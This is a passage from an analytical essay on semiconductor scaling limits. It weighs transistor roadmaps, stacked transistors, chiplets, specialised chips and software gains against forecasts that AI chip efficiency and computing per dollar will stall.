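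The model also leaves out stacked chips and does not treat heat explicitly. AMD reports that its MI300X, which stacks several chiplets, reached about 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second in 2023, which is above the bottom of the forecast range.

The date of the size limit is easy to recompute. Leading GPUs used a "5 nm" process in 2022. Getting from 5 to 1.5 takes log₂(5/1.5), or 1.74, halvings. At 4.76 years each, that is 8.3 years, which reproduces the model's median of 2030. Changing one number at a time gives:

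| Floor | Years to halve process size | Shrinking ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 4.76 | 2025 |
| 1.5 nm | 4.76 | 2030 |
| 0.7 nm | 4.76 | 2035 |
| 1.5 nm | 7 | 2034 |
| 0.7 nm | 7 | 2042 |

The date thus varies by ten years across the range of floors that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found in the literature. The top row is already out of date, because TSMC's "2 nm" process entered production in late 2025.

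### Floors in the industry's roadmaps

Engineers' roadmaps use real dimensions. The 2024 edition of the IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems covers 15 years of mass production, and IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists a 2025 update as the latest release. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) gives the roadmap's gate length targets as 14 nanometres in 2025 and 12 in both 2031 and 2037. Supply voltage falls only from 0.65 to 0.6 volts, which saves 15% of the switching energy. *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* (Hiramoto and Wakabayashi) plots the 2024 edition's projections, in which the sizes in node names keep shrinking at nearly the old pace while gains in speed and energy efficiency slow and power density rises.

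Forecasters have lately overestimated how much gate spacing would shrink. A 2017 white paper for the IEEE's roadmap assumed that gates could get as close as 24 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse. Older imec slides, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, show a spacing of 36 to 40 nanometres at the A7 generation, but imec's 2026 roadmap shows 42.

Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), also from imec, explain in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* why a better channel would not help much. Molybdenum disulphide works with much shorter gates than silicon, but stacked transistors of either material need about 36 nanometres between gates at the A2 generation because their contacts take up the same space.

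The best objection to a forecast based on gate spacing is that density now depends more on logic cell height. IEEE (2023) projects that chip area per device will shrink faster than the smallest printed dimensions. A 2024 forecast on SemiWiki, an industry website, puts logic at about 757 million transistors per square millimetre in 2034, and perhaps 1,500 million with two-dimensional materials. Reaching 757 million from the estimated 313 million for TSMC's N2 would require growth of about 10% a year.

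*The pace of progress 4 years later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much further features can shrink in theory. In its data, density grew faster than its author had expected. Schedules have slipped even so, and the essay records that the target date for reducing half the spacing between lines to 8 nanometres moved from 2028 to 2033.

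Imec's roadmap is detailed enough to test which assumption matters. The calculation below starts from the N2 generation of 2025 and multiplies gate spacing by cell height, as before.

| Assumption | Density gain | Last step | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imec's plan | × 3.2 | 2038 | 9.5% |
| Gates never get closer than 42 nm | × 3.0 | 2038 | 8.9% |
| Gates reach 36 nm by A3 | × 3.5 | 2038 | 10.2% |
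| Four years between generations | × 3.2 | 2045 | 6.1% |
| No further gain after A10 because stacked transistors fail | × 1.5 | 2030–31 | 8%, then none |

The minimum gate spacing hardly affects when density growth ends. The time between generations shifts the end by seven years, with a slower industry reaching its last step later. A forecast that gives only the end year can therefore make a decade of slow progress look like good news. Stacked transistors have the largest effect. Without them or another way to shorten the cells, density growth ends around 2031.

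The expected date for stacked transistors keeps moving. imec's 2025 roadmap, as benb summarised it on SemiWiki's forum, put their arrival in 2031, and the 2026 version puts it in 2033. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes another imec timeline, in which 2034 marks the end of development rather than the start of production.

The plan also needs density to grow faster than it does now. Its first step, a 1.2-fold gain by 2028, matches TSMC's claim for A14. From 2028 to 2038 the plan requires density gains of about 10% a year, but the only later process for which TSMC has given a density figure, A13 in 2029, adds 6%.

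### Whether a new switch could arrive in time

No evidence suggests that a successor to silicon will reach production before the mid-2030s. Two-dimensional channels are the furthest along in industry planning, and imec expects them only after silicon has reached its limits.

Two-dimensional transistors face practical obstacles. Xi and colleagues found that those made in imec's own factory perform worse than the best laboratory ones, partly because the factory restricts which metals and processes engineers can use for the contacts. Both the factory and laboratory versions lag behind imec's silicon gate-all-around transistors. Even without those flaws, they would outperform silicon only with gates shorter than about 20 nanometres. In simulated circuits, high contact resistance and unwanted capacitance cancelled much of the expected gain.

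Etiemble argues that any replacement for CMOS must perform at least ten times better, judging by how earlier technologies displaced one another. That requirement is less daunting now that CMOS improves slowly. At TSMC's claimed pace, CMOS would need about 21 years to cut its energy use tenfold, so a new switch with that advantage could stay ahead long enough to repay its development, but no one has such a switch to develop.

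### Chiplets and stacking

Packaging improves a product without improving its transistors. Splitting a large chip into chiplets saves silicon because each defect ruins a smaller piece. At one random defect per ten square centimetres, a chip the size of an H100 has a 44% chance of being flawless, while a chiplet a quarter that size has an 82% chance. A maker who splits the chip into four and tests the chiplets before assembly therefore needs 46% less silicon for each working product. Using eight chiplets raises the saving to 51%, but it cannot exceed 56% however many are used. Chiplets also need extra packaging, which costs money.

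Stacked transistors offer a one-off density gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. Knobloch and colleagues expect them to reduce the area of a CMOS cell by about 40%, or 1.7 times the density, and Mujtaba reports 1.6 to 1.8 times. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) cites Intel experiments that made logic circuits 30 to 50% smaller. Further gains then require shrinking the cells again. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* acknowledges that the industry worries about how many generations stacked transistors can serve.

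Stacking whole layers of logic could in principle go on for longer, but heat limits it. Two layers with the H100's power density would give off 172 watts per square centimetre and four would give off 344, which would need liquid cooling in or near the silicon. Designers can also run the layers more slowly at a lower voltage, as they did with multiple cores, but the supply voltage is already so low that they cannot repeat this often. A second layer also does not make transistors cheaper, because the factory has to process it too.

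Stacking helps most with memory. Imec's plan moves memory into the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the chips in a package. Always Be Curious reports that the plan raises memory density there from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, in about 2041. The bandwidth from this memory to the processor grows 200-fold between A14 and A2.

The whole chip's efficiency improves by less than these multiples. If moving data takes half of a chip's energy and nearby memory cuts that part tenfold, total energy falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if moving data took no energy, the gain would be only twofold.

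### Specialised chips

A specialised chip leaves out the hardware that lets a general-purpose processor run any program, and uses the area and energy saved for one kind of calculation. Designing one has a large fixed cost, and its advantage shrinks as general-purpose processors improve. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth calculated how many units a specialised chip must sell to break even if it is 100 times as fast as a general-purpose processor. The number fell from about 83,000 when general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year to about 15,000 at 8% a year.

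The slowdown therefore makes specialisation worthwhile for more tasks, which is a good objection to forecasts that extend one trend while holding the rest fixed. But Thompson and Spanuth argue that each group of users that leaves for specialised chips takes money away from general-purpose chips, which then improve even more slowly for everyone else.

*The Accelerator Wall* (2019), by Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, makes the strongest case that gains from specialised chips will run out. Fuchs and Wentzlaff separated the gains due to better transistors from those due to better design. Over several generations, Bitcoin-mining chips became about 500 times as fast per unit of area. Better transistors contributed a factor of about 300, and better design a factor of only 1.7. Once a circuit does only the required calculation, designers have little left to remove, and further gains depend mostly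 on better transistors.

Bitcoin mining is an extreme case, because the calculation never changes. AI chips have more to gain, since their designers can change the layout, the number formats and the calculations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast of AI progress, reports that Nvidia's last two generations each roughly doubled the operations per second that a transistor delivers. About half of that gain came from running the chips hotter and half from better layout. If design alone continued to add 50% every three years, the gain would be about sevenfold in 15 years, although the paper forecasts diminishing returns.

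Chips can get faster without becoming more efficient. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) examined more than 4,000 processors in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* and found that GPUs had also gained speed from higher clock frequencies, larger power budgets and bigger chips. Bigger chips cost more, and a standard EUV machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres at once. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills that area.

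### Software

Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues showed how much speed ordinary programs waste in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). They multiplied two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an 18-core computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same method took nine minutes in C, a language closer to the hardware. Spreading the work over all the cores reduced the time to 70 seconds, and reordering it to keep the data in fast memory reduced it to under 4 seconds. Using instructions that process several numbers at once brought it to 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program.

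But the last version already ran at about 40% of the processor's peak speed, so nobody could make it more than about 2.5 times faster on that machine without a method that needs less arithmetic. The starting point was also unusually slow. Professionals who multiply large matrices use library routines that already contain most of these improvements, so the large speedups are in less carefully written programs, where programmers have to find them one at a time.

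Unlike better hardware, new methods reduce the amount of computing that a task needs. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of AI models fell five- to tenfold a year for the leading models. That fall reflects better hardware and price competition as well as better algorithms. If hardware performance per dollar improved by 49% a year over the same period, it would account for between a sixth and a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

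For anyone who wants a result and doesn't care how many operations it takes, that is the most important objection to the near-halt argument. But it doesn't contradict the argument's literal conclusion, because computing per dollar could stand still while better methods kept lowering the cost of an answer. No physical law determines how long researchers will keep finding such methods, and a cost reduction of this size in a young field is poor evidence about fields such as weather simulation, where programmers have worked on the same problems for decades.

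### How much of the progress depends on transistors

The power saving that TSMC claims for A14 over N2 equals an energy-efficiency gain of 10 to 13% a year. The efficiency of AI chips has been growing 40% a year, so transistors improving at the announced pace would supply about a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If every other source of improvement stopped, efficiency would still grow fast enough until the end of the decade to double every six or seven years. If transistors stopped improving and everything else continued, efficiency would grow by about 26% a year. Growth would fall below 5% a year only if both transistors and the other sources failed to deliver.

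How long the rest can continue depends on the ceiling. Ho and colleagues put it at about 207 times the H100's efficiency, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts it at about 100 times for chips of the current kind. If efficiency grew 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, which is faster than the trend for graphics processors in general, chips would reach these ceilings in about 2038 and 2036. They would reach the more cautious ceiling of 11 times in 2029, and if the trend has held since 2022, they have less than a factor of three left before that ceiling. In practice growth would slow well before the limit, so the trend could last until these dates at the latest.

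The outlook for computing per dollar is more doubtful. With the cost of a transistor flat, a dollar buys more computing only if each transistor does more work or sellers accept lower margins. If layout improves at the rate in the 2023 forecast, computing per dollar would grow about 14% a year, less than a third of the recent 49% but still well above a near-halt. Nvidia sells its AI chips for several times what they cost to make, so lower margins would also help, but only once.

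The world's computing power could grow quickly even if a dollar bought no more of it. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If performance per dollar contributed a factor of 1.5, spending on chips contributed the remaining factor of 1.7. Spending can grow without better transistors, but only if buyers still find the chips worth the money, which is harder when each year's chips are hardly better value than the last.
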